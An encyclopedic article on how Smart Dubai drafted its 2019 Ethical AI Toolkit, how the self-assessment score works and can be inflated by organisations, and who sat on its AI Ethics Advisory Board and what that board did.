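# Smart Dubai's AI Ethics Advisory Board and the drafting of Dubai's AI ethics framework

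## What Smart Dubai published in January 2019

Smart Dubai, the digital-government office of the emirate of Dubai, drafted ethical principles and guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018. It published them on 8 January 2019 as the Ethical AI Toolkit, along with a questionnaire that organisations could use to score their own AI systems. Its AI Ethics Advisory Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, first met in March 2019.

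At the launch, the Dubai Media Office (2019) wrote that Smart Dubai was still establishing the board, whose members would review the guidelines and help improve them. Smart Dubai's (2019) report of the board's first meeting also places the meeting after the launch. Both sources are official announcements, as are most sources on the toolkit, but there is little reason to doubt the dates they give.

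### Smart Dubai and its AI Lab

The government of Dubai set up the office under a 2015 law, according to Gulf News' *Smart Dubai Office is now Smart Dubai Department*. Trade Arabia's *Dubai ruler issues new laws for Smart City* describes its job as writing the emirate's information technology policies and plans, supervising the move to digital services and approving joint projects between government departments. The office became a department in 2020 and part of the Dubai Digital Authority, or Digital Dubai, in 2021.

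Its authority stopped at the emirate. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates with a federal government above them, and that government appointed its own minister of state for AI in 2017. The minister's office, the UAE AI Office, made national policy; Smart Dubai worked for the government of Dubai alone. (In June 2026 the federal government moved the AI Office's functions to a new body, as the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* reported.)

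Smart Dubai was already building AI services before it wrote about their ethics. In October 2016 it worked with IBM and the emirate's economic department to launch Saad, a service that answers questions about business licences. In March 2017 it launched the AI Lab, also with IBM. Cities Today's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the Lab "a production line of AI use cases for the city". The Lab trained government employees and students, ran workshops in which departments built prototypes, and helped them put the prototypes into service. According to *Dubai’s Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2018) by Wesam Lootah, then chief executive of Smart Dubai's technology arm, IBM supplied expertise, training and trial versions, and government entities paid nothing.

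Lootah's interview suggests how the office thought about risk at that point. He said departments chose projects by feasibility, including data quality, and by likely benefit, which covered strategy, innovation, happiness and money. He did not list harm to the people affected. When the interviewer asked how Smart Dubai dealt with liability for a wrong answer from Saad, Lootah replied that the service drew on up-to-date government data and that government experts kept teaching it, but he did not say who was responsible when an error occurred.

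### Principles, guidelines and a questionnaire

The toolkit has three parts. The principles are short statements of aims, the guidelines give detailed advice on some of those aims, and the self-assessment tool turns the advice into a scored questionnaire. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* lists the intended users as government entities that buy or build AI, companies that supply it to them or to the public, and any individual interested in the subject.

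Nothing Smart Dubai published is binding. Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, then its director general, said at the launch that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules", but that organisations still needed guidance and regulators needed to start learning. The Dubai Media Office added that companies were each handling ethics in their own way, and that some might hold back on research because they could not tell what governments would do next. Smart Dubai prepared the text by comparing existing work and consulting government bodies and companies.

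Two months later, Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, wrote about critics who held that ethical principles for AI were too broad to mean anything and that governments would do better to train their staff in good judgement. He did not necessarily disagree, and he wondered whether Smart Dubai would still be occupied with its toolkit in three years. He thought the self-assessment tool set Dubai's work apart.

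The principles consist of twelve statements under four headings. Song, in *Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a case study by an employee of the Dubai Digital Authority for a United Nations smart-cities initiative, gives them all. In lightly shortened form they are:

| Heading | Statements |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Make AI systems fair. Make them accountable. Make them transparent. Make them as explainable as technically possible. |
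| Security | AI systems will be safe, secure and under human control. They should have no ability to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously. |
| Humanity | AI systems should have human values and benefit society. There should be a plan for a future of increasingly intelligent systems. |
| Inclusiveness | Governance of AI should be a global effort. All of society should share the benefits. AI systems should promote human values, freedom and dignity. They should respect people's privacy. |

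The guidelines expand only the four statements in the first row. It is understandable that they don't expand some of the other eight, since a software company in Dubai cannot make the governance of AI a global effort. But a developer can do a good deal about privacy and human control, and the 2019 guidelines have no chapter on either. The questionnaire likewise has one part each for fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, so it gives no separate mark for privacy or safety. A 2022 national guide added chapters on security and privacy, among other subjects.

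### Developers, operators and the weight of a decision

The guidelines' recommendations vary depending on who is reading them and what the AI system decides. The terms are easiest to follow in the later national guide, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), which the UAE AI Office produced with reference to Dubai's guidelines. Some of the guide's wording probably predates 2022, because its definition of bias cites an online dictionary accessed on 4 October 2018, when Smart Dubai was preparing its own text.

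An *AI developer organisation* is one that determines an AI system's purpose, designs it, builds it, or maintains and tunes it. An *AI operator organisation* is one that uses the system in its work or to provide a service, is its business owner, obtains and prepares data for it, or decides whether to go ahead with a proposed use. If a company builds a facial recognition system and sells it to a border force, the company is the developer and the border force is the operator. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both.

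A *significant decision* is one that could significantly affect at least one person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or have a legal or similar effect on that person. The guide's example is making an employee redundant. Small decisions also count if together they have a large effect on society, as a website's choices about what to show each of its millions of visitors may. A *critical decision* is a significant decision about an individual that has a very large effect or especially high stakes, such as a court's verdict on a defendant who faces a life sentence.

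The guide's advice differs by class. In the UAE Government's wording, an operator whose system informs significant decisions "should" give the people affected a way to challenge them, while one whose system informs non-significant decisions "should consider" doing so. For critical decisions, the guide also recommends external auditing of the system.

### How the self-assessment tool works

To use Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, an organisation first describes its system and uses a table to classify the system's decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The class determines which guidelines apply. This procedure is taken from the current version of the tool's page, which must date from 2021 or later because it names Digital Dubai as the owner.

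The organisation then rates its own performance on each guideline as Full, Partial, None or Not applicable, and must explain any Not applicable rating. Under each guideline, it also ticks the mitigation methods it has used, adds any others, and answers questions about them. A results page then shows an overall percentage and marks important gaps in red.

Only the ratings count towards the percentage. Smart Dubai notes that the rating, the mitigations and the written answers need not correspond, so an organisation can tick no mitigation at all and still rate itself Full. The ticked boxes and answers are there to make a team think, and perhaps to help a colleague who later asks what a rating meant. (Song describes the tool as a measure of "AI readiness", covering data, technical and organisational readiness. That does not match the tool's own instructions, which concern ethical performance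 throughout.)

The arithmetic is simple. In Smart Dubai's explanation of the results, Full earns 1 point, Partial 0.7, and None or Not applicable 0. The tool multiplies the points for each guideline by a weight, which is higher for a "should" guideline than for a "should consider" guideline. It adds up the results and divides by the total that the organisation would have reached with Full on every applicable guideline:

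score = (sum of weight × points) ÷ (sum of weights) × 100%

A score above 70% is "decent", and 50% to 70% is moderate. Below 50%, the organisation should take more mitigating measures before it goes ahead. Smart Dubai cautions that even a score of 100% means only that a system meets the minimum guidelines for its class, and does not certify it as fully ethical.

### A worked example

Smart Dubai's explanation gives no figures for the two weights, so this example uses illustrative weights of 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider". Suppose a housing department uses an AI system to decide who receives a grant. These decisions are significant because a refusal can change a person's circumstances. Suppose also that ten guidelines apply, six of them "should" guidelines, and that the department does everything they recommend except give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result.

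| Guidelines | Weight of each | Rating | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five "should" guidelines | 2 | Full (1) | 10 | 10 |
| One "should" guideline, on challenging decisions | 2 | None (0) | 0 | 2 |
| Four "should consider" guidelines | 1 | Full (1) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 14 | 16 |

The department scores 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, which is well within the "decent" range. The guideline on appeals may be the only one that matters to an applicant who was wrongly refused, and the percentage doesn't show that the department offers no appeal.

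The results page flags any guideline that applies to the class of decision, carries the higher recommendation level and has no measures in place to meet it. The guideline on appeals meets all three conditions in this case, so its number appears in a red box, with advice to do more before the project proceeds. A manager who receives only the percentage will not see this alert.

However, the alert is easy to remove. If the department sets up a complaints email address that nobody reads and changes its rating from None to Partial, its score rises to 15.4 out of 16, or 96.25%. The red box should also disappear, since the alert is for guidelines on which an organisation has taken no measures.

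Partial ratings are generally generous. An organisation that rates itself Partial on every guideline scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights, because each guideline earns seven-tenths of its maximum. That is the top of the moderate band. If it then raises one "should consider" guideline to Full, the example's score becomes 71.9%. The system is now rated "decent", with no alerts, although it does not fully meet any of the guidelines that Smart Dubai recommends most strongly.

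The housing department could also avoid an alert by classifying its decisions as non-significant. The advice on appeals would then weaken from "should" to "should consider", at least in the national guide's wording, and a "should consider" guideline never triggers an alert. With everything else unchanged, the department would score 14 out of 15, or 93.3%. Misclassifying the decisions by accident would have the same effect.

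A rating of Not applicable scores zero, the same as None, so an organisation that judges a guideline irrelevant and explains why gets the same score as one that ignores it. This gives a team that cares about its percentage a reason to claim Partial instead.

An outside reviewer could correct most of this by reading the explanations and asking for evidence, but the tool has none. Smart Dubai states that it is for self-assessment only and that nobody will audit, check or regulate its use "during this time". On the same page, Smart Dubai advises against putting a system into use below a certain level of performance, but the organisation itself decides whether it has reached that level. Dubai's electricity and water utility was assessing its own projects when it reported an average of 89.95% over 13 of them.

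The tool is more useful as a checklist for a team that wants to find its own gaps, the first purpose given in its instructions. Even then, its alerts identify problems but don't solve them. In 2020, Smart Dubai's *Ethical AI Toolkit Request for Information* asked companies, universities and other public bodies to propose practical tools that would reduce the "red flags" from the office's questionnaire. The office wrote that if it was going to tell developers to explain their systems better, it wanted to be able to give them the means to do so.

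## How the text was drafted and who was consulted

A team inside Smart Dubai wrote the principles and guidelines. Aisha bin Bishr, the director general, told the newspaper The National at a Google conference in Amsterdam in late 2018, "We have a specific team developing what we call AI principles and ethics" (Corkery, *How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'*). She gave no details, but called the first draft "much aligned" with the seven principles Google had published that year.

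The online copy of the interview is undated, but its contents suggest November 2018. Corkery wrote that Google had announced a $25 million grant programme "last month", and *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018) dates that announcement to late October. Smart Dubai therefore had a first draft about two months before it published the toolkit and about four months before the board met.

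It is less clear which part of the office did the work. Song credits the AI Lab. The National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Guide*, a federal publication, credits the Dubai Data Establishment, the office's data arm. Younus Al Nasser, who ran the Establishment, spoke for the toolkit at its launch and again a year later, which favours the second account. But bin Bishr said that the team would learn to use the principles in its own work, which fits the Lab better. The two units may well have shared the job. None of these sources names an individual author.

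Song's case study places the board after the launch, although an earlier sentence mentions the toolkit's creation and the board's formation together, which could make the board look like a co-author.

### How close the text is to Google's

Google published its principles in June 2018, after its employees had protested against its work with the US military on technology to improve drone strikes. The text has two parts: seven objectives for AI, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. (Google revised it in February 2025, so the comparison here is with the original.)

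| Google's text | Closest statement in Dubai's principles |
|---|---|
| Be socially beneficial | AI systems should have human values and benefit society; all of society should share the benefits |
| Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Make AI systems fair |
| Be built and tested for safety | AI systems will be safe, secure and under human control |
| Be accountable to people | Make AI systems accountable, and as explainable as technically possible |
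| Incorporate privacy design principles | AI systems should respect people's privacy |
| Uphold high standards of scientific excellence | None |
| Be made available for uses that accord with these principles | None |
| Excluded: technologies likely to cause overall harm | AI systems should benefit society |
| Excluded: weapons | AI systems should have no ability to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously |
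| Excluded: surveillance that violates international norms | None, apart from the statement on privacy |
| Excluded: purposes that contravene international law and human rights | AI systems should promote human values, freedom and dignity |

Five of Google's seven objectives have a close counterpart in Dubai's text, so bin Bishr's description was fair, at least for the published version. This overlap doesn't show that her team worked from Google's list, because fairness, safety, accountability and privacy were the usual subjects of such documents by 2018. She was also speaking at a Google event, where a compliment to the host would be natural. *AI and Ethics in the UAE* (2019), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, nevertheless refers to "the role of Google's principles in shaping Smart Dubai's principles". Its sole stated evidence is bin Bishr's remark, which claims only a resemblance.

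The larger differences are in the exclusions. Google ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, whoever controls them. Dubai's statement concerns only systems that could hurt people autonomously. If software picks a target and a soldier decides whether to fire, Google's exclusion probably applies, but Dubai's statement probably doesn't.

Dubai's principles have no statement on surveillance. This matters more for a city government than for most authors, since Cities Today listed "police and security" among the services for which the AI Lab was developing uses. The UAE Government's 2022 guide later added one with wording close to Google's, advising against surveillance that violates "internationally and/or UAE's accepted standards" of privacy, dignity and rights.

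Dubai also added a separate principle on transparency, a call for global governance of AI, and a call to plan for a future of increasingly intelligent systems. Google's list has neither call. Both are closer in spirit to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements from a 2017 meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in California. Those principles cover long-term issues as well as present ones. The national guide's advice to cooperate in order "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" repeats an Asilomar phrase almost word for word. If that advice came from Dubai's text, the drafters borrowed from more than one source.

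The two documents also differ in whom they commit. Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its own research, products and business decisions. Smart Dubai was mostly advising other organisations, and its principles do not name any project the office would turn down.

### What the drafters read

The Dubai Media Office called the team's comparison of existing work "a benchmarking exercise" but did not list the texts the team compared. The 2019 guidelines might list them, but the original version does not seem to be publicly available.

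The national guide drew on Dubai's guidelines, and its bibliography offers some clues to how they were drafted. The first part consists mainly of works from 2019 to 2022, followed by a long run of entries in which every dated item is from 2015 to 2018. This second group includes a British government framework for data science, a Canadian white paper on AI in government, a discussion paper from Singapore's data protection regulator, the French Villani report on national AI strategy and the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning. Someone seems to have put newer works in front of an older reading list.

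That older list could be Dubai's, which would fit with the guide's dictionary citation, dated about a month before bin Bishr spoke of a first draft. But the federal AI office may have had its own notes from 2018, so neither the list nor the citation can show when Dubai was drafting unless it also appears in the 2019 guidelines.

If the material came from Dubai, the drafters took examples as well as ideas from abroad. The guide illustrates appeals with a bank that lets customers contest an automated loan decision, an example adapted from a European Commission page on data protection. It illustrates explanations with an American rule on rejected credit applications and a British website for women with breast cancer. A note to the advice on tracing a system's reasoning refers to a product of IBM, Smart Dubai's partner in the AI Lab.

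### Who was consulted

The Dubai Media Office named twelve bodies that gave feedback before publication. Seven were government entities:

- the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority
- the Dubai Electronic Security Centre
- the Dubai Health Authority
- the Roads and Transport Authority
- Dubai Municipality
- the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority
- the Dubai Land Department

The other five were companies: Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms operator Etisalat and the professional services firm PwC. Some of the twelve later gained seats on the board. The announcement introduced the names with "such as" and "including", so Smart Dubai may have asked others.

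These were sensible bodies to ask whether the advice was workable, since a health authority knows what records it keeps and a software company knows what its products can explain. But they were mostly regulators and likely buyers or sellers of AI. The list has no university and no group representing patients, tenants or other people subject to automated decisions. Applicants would usually want the text to say "should", but an organisation that would have to run an appeals process has some reason to prefer "should consider".

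Nobody outside the process can tell whether such a request was made or granted, because no drafts, submissions or accounts of what the submissions changed appear to be public. Song's case study concludes that engaging many stakeholders was "instrumental" in bringing in diverse views early, but it gives no example of a view that altered the text. Google was consulted and also wrote a similar document, but its comments might have brought the two texts closer together or had no effect.

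Simmons & Simmons saw a general problem with companies influencing public ethics codes. The firm argued that a company's first duty is to its shareholders and a government's is to its citizens, and that these duties can clash. It wanted the state to take the lead. Smart Dubai did draft the text itself, which partly addresses this concern, but without the submissions there is no way to check how far it departed from what the companies wanted.

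The European Commission worked more openly, publishing a draft of its AI ethics guidelines for comment in December 2018, with the final version due the following April. Smart Dubai invited criticism after publishing its guidelines, through a feedback form and other means. Smart Dubai (2020) reported that it had since held sessions to study how people used the self-assessment tool and had consulted on improvements to the guidelines, but this work could affect only later versions.

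### Why voluntary guidance

Bin Bishr avoided fixed rules because the field was immature and because she feared restrictions that "could stifle innovation". Both reasons allow for rules later, and in 2020 Al Nasser said he hoped governments would eventually use the guidelines as a blueprint for AI laws. But Andrew Collinge, the Smart Dubai adviser, saw "no clear path to hard(er) regulation" and preferred what he called learning by doing.

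The European Union had already legislated on one part of the field. Its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or other significant effects on a person. As Simmons & Simmons explained in March 2019, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person consents, or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. The national guide's definition of a significant decision is very similar, and its loan example comes from the European Commission's explanation of the GDPR. The guide thus adapted a binding rule into a recommendation.

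Still, the European rule also shows why a regulator might hesitate, since it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Simmons & Simmons pointed out that a system could fall outside the rule because a human takes some part in the decision, even if that involvement makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Dubai's advice on appeals, at least as the national guide words it, avoids this gap by covering decisions that AI merely informs, but nobody has to follow it.

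Smart Dubai's argument about trust is weaker. The Dubai Media Office wrote that confidence in AI would grow as the public saw companies following advice published openly online. But reading the advice doesn't tell people whether a company follows it, and Smart Dubai does not check the scores.

### Why a city wrote its own text

Dubai did not wait for the Commission or for the IEEE, an engineers' professional body whose work on ethical design Collinge praised. He argued that remote national and international bodies could not match a city's closeness to the places where people develop and use AI. He wrote that much of AI's effect would come through city services and that residents' trust was at stake. He cited Sidewalk Toronto, a data-heavy redevelopment project that had raised public concern about privacy.

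Smart Dubai gave another reason in a 2019 opinion article in The National. Dubai's people come from more than 200 nationalities and ethnicities, and the office wanted AI applications to be ethical for all of them. That diversity is a good reason to care about fairness, but it could equally be a reason to use an international text.

Collinge's argument works better for the self-assessment tool than for the principles. A city office can watch its departments fill in a questionnaire and fix the questions that confuse them, which is the kind of feedback Collinge hoped for. The twelve principles contain nothing specific to Dubai. Corkery described the project as a way to uphold "the UAE's values", but the published statements do not identify any. Smart Dubai may have deliberately kept the principles general, since its *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* gives the eventual goal as widespread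 agreement "not just in Dubai but around the world".

The office wanted one text for everyone in the emirate. At the launch it was concerned about companies having their own approaches to ethics, but by 2020 Al Nasser was making the same point about public bodies, saying the guidelines were there to "avoid having every entity set its own rules". The Government of Dubai Media Office likewise warned of a "fragmented, incoherent approach" in *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*.

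With a shared text, a company that sells to both the health authority and the transport authority can prepare one set of answers, and officials in different departments can compare their experiences. Voluntary guidance cannot guarantee this, since any department may ignore it. But a department can choose to bind itself, as the Roads and Transport Authority did when it made the toolkit mandatory for its own AI systems. The drawback is that the same advice must suit very different uses. The AI Lab's projects included a system to detect when emergency patients were getting worse, a school finder and a tool for assessing risk in customs declarations.

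### Are the principles too broad?

Critics who preferred training officials in good judgement worried that advice covering all of these uses might give no one much guidance. Collinge partly agreed and accepted that other policy instruments might work better.

He defended publishing the principles as a signal that ethics matters if people are to adopt AI, and that managing AI's benefits and risks takes leadership and partnership. This doesn't really answer the critics, because a vague text can send the same signal as a precise one. He could have given a better reply by pointing to the rest of Smart Dubai's programme. The AI Lab was already training public servants, so Dubai did not have to choose between training and principles, and the guidelines turned four of the broad statements into more specific advice.

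The guidance on fairness shows how much the detail helps. The national guide advises developers to test for bias and to avoid training a system on data that is unlikely to represent the people it will affect. A team can act on that advice, but the guide also notes that fairness has many definitions and recommends that each organisation write down its own. One lender might aim for equal approval rates across nationalities, and another for equal treatment of applicants with the same finances. These aims can conflict when finances differ between groups, yet both lenders could be following the guide. An outsider could at least see which definition each lender had chosen, if the lender published it.

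The critics' case is stronger on whether to build a system at all. Simmons & Simmons described how Dubai's education regulator was working with a start-up, Nexquare, to predict which students might drop out, how employable graduates would be and how likely a teacher was to succeed in a school. The data included students' behaviour and socioeconomic background. The firm asked whether governments should use AI for this purpose.

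The regulator could follow much of the guidelines' advice by testing its data, explaining each prediction and letting families challenge it, without considering that question. The principles on benefit to society and on freedom and dignity are relevant to it, but they are among the eight that the 2019 guidelines did not expand on. An official deciding whether to go ahead would have to rely on the judgement that the critics wanted governments to teach.

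## Who sat on the board and what it did

Smart Dubai announced at the launch that the board's task was to review and improve the published guidelines. Younus Al Nasser, who became the board's chair, later also said that the guidelines came first. In a press release on Zawya (2020), a business news site, he described the guidelines and then said, "Building on that, we formed the AI Ethics Advisory Board".

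The exact date of the first meeting is uncertain. Smart Dubai reported on 27 March 2019 that the board had met on "Thursday, March 19", but 19 March was a Tuesday. Either the weekday or the number is wrong, and the nearest Thursday was 21 March. Both dates are more than two months after the launch.

### The twelve members

Smart Dubai named twelve members in the same report.

| Member | Post in March 2019 |
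|---|---|
| Younus Al Nasser (chair) | Assistant director general of Smart Dubai and head of its data arm |
| Hessa Al Balooshi | Director of smart services, Smart Dubai |
| Okan Geray | Strategic planning adviser, Smart Dubai |
| Marwan Bin Haidar | Executive vice president for innovation and the future, Dubai Electricity and Water Authority |
| Khaled AlRazooqi | Head of the AI department, Dubai Police |
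| Marwan AlZarouni | Director of information services, Dubai Electronic Security Centre |
| Fadi Salem | Director of policy research, Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government |
| Cyrus Hodes | Member of an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Bashar Kilani | Region executive, IBM Middle East |
| Hazar Alzaki | Head of government affairs, Microsoft Gulf |
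| Selim Edde | Head of public policy and government relations, Google |
| Erica Crosland | Senior associate at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland |

Three members, including the chair, worked for Smart Dubai and three for other Dubai agencies. Technology companies had another three seats. The rest went to a government policy school, an OECD expert and a law firm.

Hodes had closer ties to the UAE government than his title suggests. The OECD listed him as the UAE's participant in the expert group and as adviser to the country's AI minister. A short biography, *Cyrus Hodes* (2018), gives the same post and adds that he was a partner in FoundersX, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young AI companies. If he was still advising the minister in March 2019, eight of the twelve board members, including him, held posts with public bodies in the UAE.

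Smart Dubai presented the board as broader than this. Collinge called it "deliberately diverse" and listed academics and ethics experts among its members. In Express Computer's *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, Al Nasser said the board included leaders from academia as well as industry and government. Cities Today had printed almost the same sentence, so both probably came from Smart Dubai's publicity.

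Fadi Salem is the only academic on the published list. He was qualified: ERF's *Fadi Salem*, a profile by an economic research network, lists an Oxford doctorate in public policy and several expert groups on digital governance. But no member came from a university department of computer science, law or philosophy, and no member's job title mentions ethics. Smart Dubai could have asked its university partner, an Oxford research centre with which it agreed in 2018 to exchange expertise on AI and other technologies (Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, 2018).

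The list also has no civil-society organisation, trade union or residents' group. The OECD's group of more than fifty had no residents' group either, but it included two members from trade union bodies and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, alongside staff from IBM and Microsoft. A city board of twelve can't represent so many interests, but Smart Dubai could have given one of its three seats to someone who spoke for the people affected by automated decisions.

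Five of the twelve consulted bodies gained seats: the electricity and water authority, the Electronic Security Centre, IBM, Microsoft and Google. The other seven, including the health authority, the roads authority and PwC, did not. Counting Smart Dubai's staff, eight of the twelve members came from organisations that had written the guidelines or commented on them before publication. Al Nasser ran the data arm that a federal publication credits with drafting the guidelines. These members knew the text well, but newcomers might have asked sooner why it had no chapter on privacy.

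### Technology companies as members

There is a reasonable case for giving technology companies seats. IBM, Microsoft and Google had practical experience of the problems the guidelines address. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), a survey of auditing methods, lists IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool. The guidelines were also voluntary, and a company may be more willing to follow advice that it helped to improve.

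The choice of Alzaki and Edde weakens the argument from expertise, because their jobs were to represent their companies to governments. They could pass on what their colleagues knew, but an engineer who had built a fairness tool would have been better able to explain what it misses.

The companies also had business with the office they were advising. IBM had helped to set up the AI Lab, and in October 2018 it signed another memorandum with Smart Dubai. According to Smart Dubai (2018), IBM would support pilot projects and provide training for a planned Data Science Lab. Al Nasser welcomed the agreement on Smart Dubai's behalf. Five months later, he chaired the advisory board, which included an IBM executive.

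Microsoft reached an agreement with Smart Dubai within weeks of the board's first meeting. CXO Insight Middle East's *Smart Dubai, Microsoft join forces to accelerate digital transformation* (2019) describes a memorandum under which Microsoft would speed up the government's adoption of its cloud services, train public employees and help plan the rollout of new platforms in other departments. In the same month, Microsoft signed a separate memorandum with the federal AI minister covering AI governance and ethics, according to its *UAE Government Adopts a Dynamic Model of AI Governance and Ethics* (2019). Microsoft was working with both governments on AI ethics while Dubai was preparing to buy more of its services.

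Suppose the board had discussed whether to recommend outside audits for all significant decisions, not only critical ones. Audits cost money and can turn up faults, so the recommendation could have made Microsoft's products harder to sell. Microsoft's representative would have been advising on it, and Smart Dubai would have been weighing advice from a company it relied on for training. The recommendation could have ended up weaker even if everyone acted in good faith.

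Advisory bodies often deal with such conflicts by having members declare their interests and leave discussions that affect their employers. Smart Dubai's announcements mention no such rule, and the board's minutes do not appear to be public. There is no evidence that any company misused its seat, but outsiders have little to check.

### What the board could decide

Smart Dubai's staff sometimes made the board sound powerful. Collinge wrote that it would "govern" the AI Lab and the toolkit and give them strategic direction. Al Nasser told Express Computer that the board was "overseeing" the toolkit's future development.

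Smart Dubai's report of the first meeting describes a more modest mandate. The board was to explore how AI ethics applied in Dubai, look for policy instruments that could adapt as the technology changed, and offer strategic advice on regulation and innovation. Al Nasser said the board would provide "assistance, guidance, and recommendations".

The board was probably only advisory. The announcements mention no power to approve a new version of the guidelines, stop a project or require a department to do anything. Members could have recommended that the AI Lab drop a system, but Smart Dubai could have declined without telling the public. Their advice would also have gone to Smart Dubai through a chair who was one of its own senior officials.

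According to Song's ITU case study, *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, Smart Dubai left individual organisations to carry out the principles and comply with them, so there was little enforcement for a board to direct.

The board had no announced role in federal policy either. Al Nasser told Express Computer that Smart Dubai itself was advising the federal AI council on nationwide principles, and he did not mention the board when describing that work. He did say after the board's first meeting that the goal was an ethical framework "for the use of AI in the UAE", which sounds national.

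### Four recorded meetings

Public sources record four meetings up to 2021. The table separates what members did from what they were there to hear.

| Meeting | What members did | What others presented |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Discussed the board's vision, mission and objectives, and agreed a roadmap | Nothing recorded |
| Reported on 2 February 2020 | Settled the direction of the data arm's work on AI ethics for 2020, and discussed plans to improve the guidelines | Figures on use of the toolkit |
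| 13 August 2020 | Gave feedback on 18 proposals for ethics tools | A PwC talk on AI audits, and a member's talk on contact tracing |
| 2021, exact date unknown | Held a meeting that led to a training course | Nothing recorded |

In March 2019 Smart Dubai described the first meeting as one of three planned for that year. No report of the other two seems to exist. Smart Dubai did publicise similar events. Its *2nd meeting of the Dubai Future Council for Blockchain* (2019) covers the August meeting of another advisory group, chaired by Smart Dubai's director general. The lack of reports therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the AI board's other 2019 meetings did not take place. However, the board's 2021 meeting is known only from a passing reference in an article, so the board could have met again in 2019 without an announcement.

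At its first meeting, the board discussed its organisation and agreed a roadmap for future work. The roadmap does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare the later meetings with it.

The board came closest to a decision at the meeting reported in February 2020. Smart Dubai wrote that members "discussed and finalised" the future direction of its data team's work on safe and ethical AI. That could mean they chose between options or endorsed a plan the staff had prepared. Al Nasser ran both the data team and the board, so he would have been on both sides of the discussion. The usability sessions and the consultation on improvements, which Smart Dubai announced at the same time, were its staff's work.

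### The 2020 request for tools

At its August 2020 meeting, the board discussed the responses to Smart Dubai's request for information, in which Smart Dubai had asked for practical tools to reduce the red flags in the questionnaire's results.

Smart Dubai planned to buy in two stages. It would first use the responses to learn what the market offered, then write a request for proposals with detailed requirements. It preferred tools that developers could use without help, and wanted to build and test them jointly with suppliers. In return, it could offer its data expertise and access to local companies for trials.

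According to Zawya's press release, 18 proposals arrived from consultancies, specialist AI companies and university start-ups. Smart Dubai's team reviewed them and the board gave feedback. The published account doesn't include the feedback, the names of the bidders or any ranking of the proposals.

The conflict of interest became real at this point, because comments on the proposals could influence the requirements for a later purchase and three members worked for companies that already made fairness tools. Those tools are free and open-source, which reduces the direct commercial interest, and it is unknown whether any member's employer submitted a proposal. If Hodes was still on the board and still a partner at his firm, he may have had a conflict too, because the firm invested in the kind of start-up that might have applied.

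PwC had no named seat on the board but spoke at the same meeting about how to audit AI systems. Its representative argued that reviews during development could inform future regulation in Dubai. PwC sells audits and has its own Responsible AI Toolkit, so it stood to benefit if the city followed this advice, but an audit would also provide the outside check that Smart Dubai's self-assessment scores lacked.

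AlZarouni then presented Dubai's work on contact tracing, including its cybersecurity and ethics. Contact tracing uses sensitive information about where people have been and whom they have met, so it was a good subject for an ethics board. But the press release describes work already done, and does not record any recommendation or suggest that the board had reviewed the work beforehand.

The next step after the meeting was to survey government and business about AI skills, current uses and likely demand for the tools. Smart Dubai did not mention the planned request for proposals. About a year later, Digital Dubai's *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI* reported that the office was still collecting answers to a similar survey. Its partners were the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Salem's school, so a university joined the work, though not as a board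 member.

The same article has the clearest example of a board meeting's results. Digital Dubai wrote that a meeting in 2021 "gave rise to a training initiative" for government decision-makers, policy leaders and staff responsible for data. The course was to teach them to consider ethical risks when designing and introducing AI systems. It is unclear from the wording who proposed or designed the course. Still, training was something an advisory board could usefully suggest, and critics of broad principles had recommended it two years earlier.

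Digital Dubai also planned to go further than self-assessment with three trials of AI assurance, meaning ways of giving outsiders reliable evidence about how a system performs. The article does not attribute the idea to the board, although PwC's talk had covered a similar topic.

### How much the toolkit was used

By February 2020, government bodies had applied the self-assessment tool to 18 AI projects, according to Smart Dubai. Fifteen belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority, which was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and made it mandatory for its AI systems. The other three were AI Lab projects with the health authority, the education regulator and Dubai Customs.

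Smart Dubai wrote that the tool had helped identify previously unnoticed ethical gaps in the roads authority's projects. This is the best available evidence that the tool was useful, because finding gaps is its main purpose. But the announcement doesn't describe any of the gaps or how the authority dealt with them. The authority's staff made the more modest claim that using the tool had taught them more about what makes an AI system transparent and accountable.

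The fifteen projects were probably a minority of the authority's AI work. In the Government of Dubai Media Office's *RTA updates 5-year Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an executive at the authority counted 32 completed AI projects and 31 under way by October 2020. That count and the figure of fifteen are eight months apart, and the authority may have assessed many more projects in between. The authority also reviewed how well its departments complied with Smart Dubai's standards, but the announcement gives no results.

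Smart Dubai also reported 17,178 visits to its web pages on the guidelines, or about 44 a day over almost thirteen months. A visit may be one person reading one page, so the total is weak evidence of how many organisations used the advice.

The electricity and water authority had assessed 13 projects by November 2020. The Government of Dubai Media Office gave their average score as 89.95%, but the authority's own announcement (DEWA, 2020) does not include this figure. The authority scored itself and had set a minimum score below which it would inspect a project more closely, but it did not publish that minimum.

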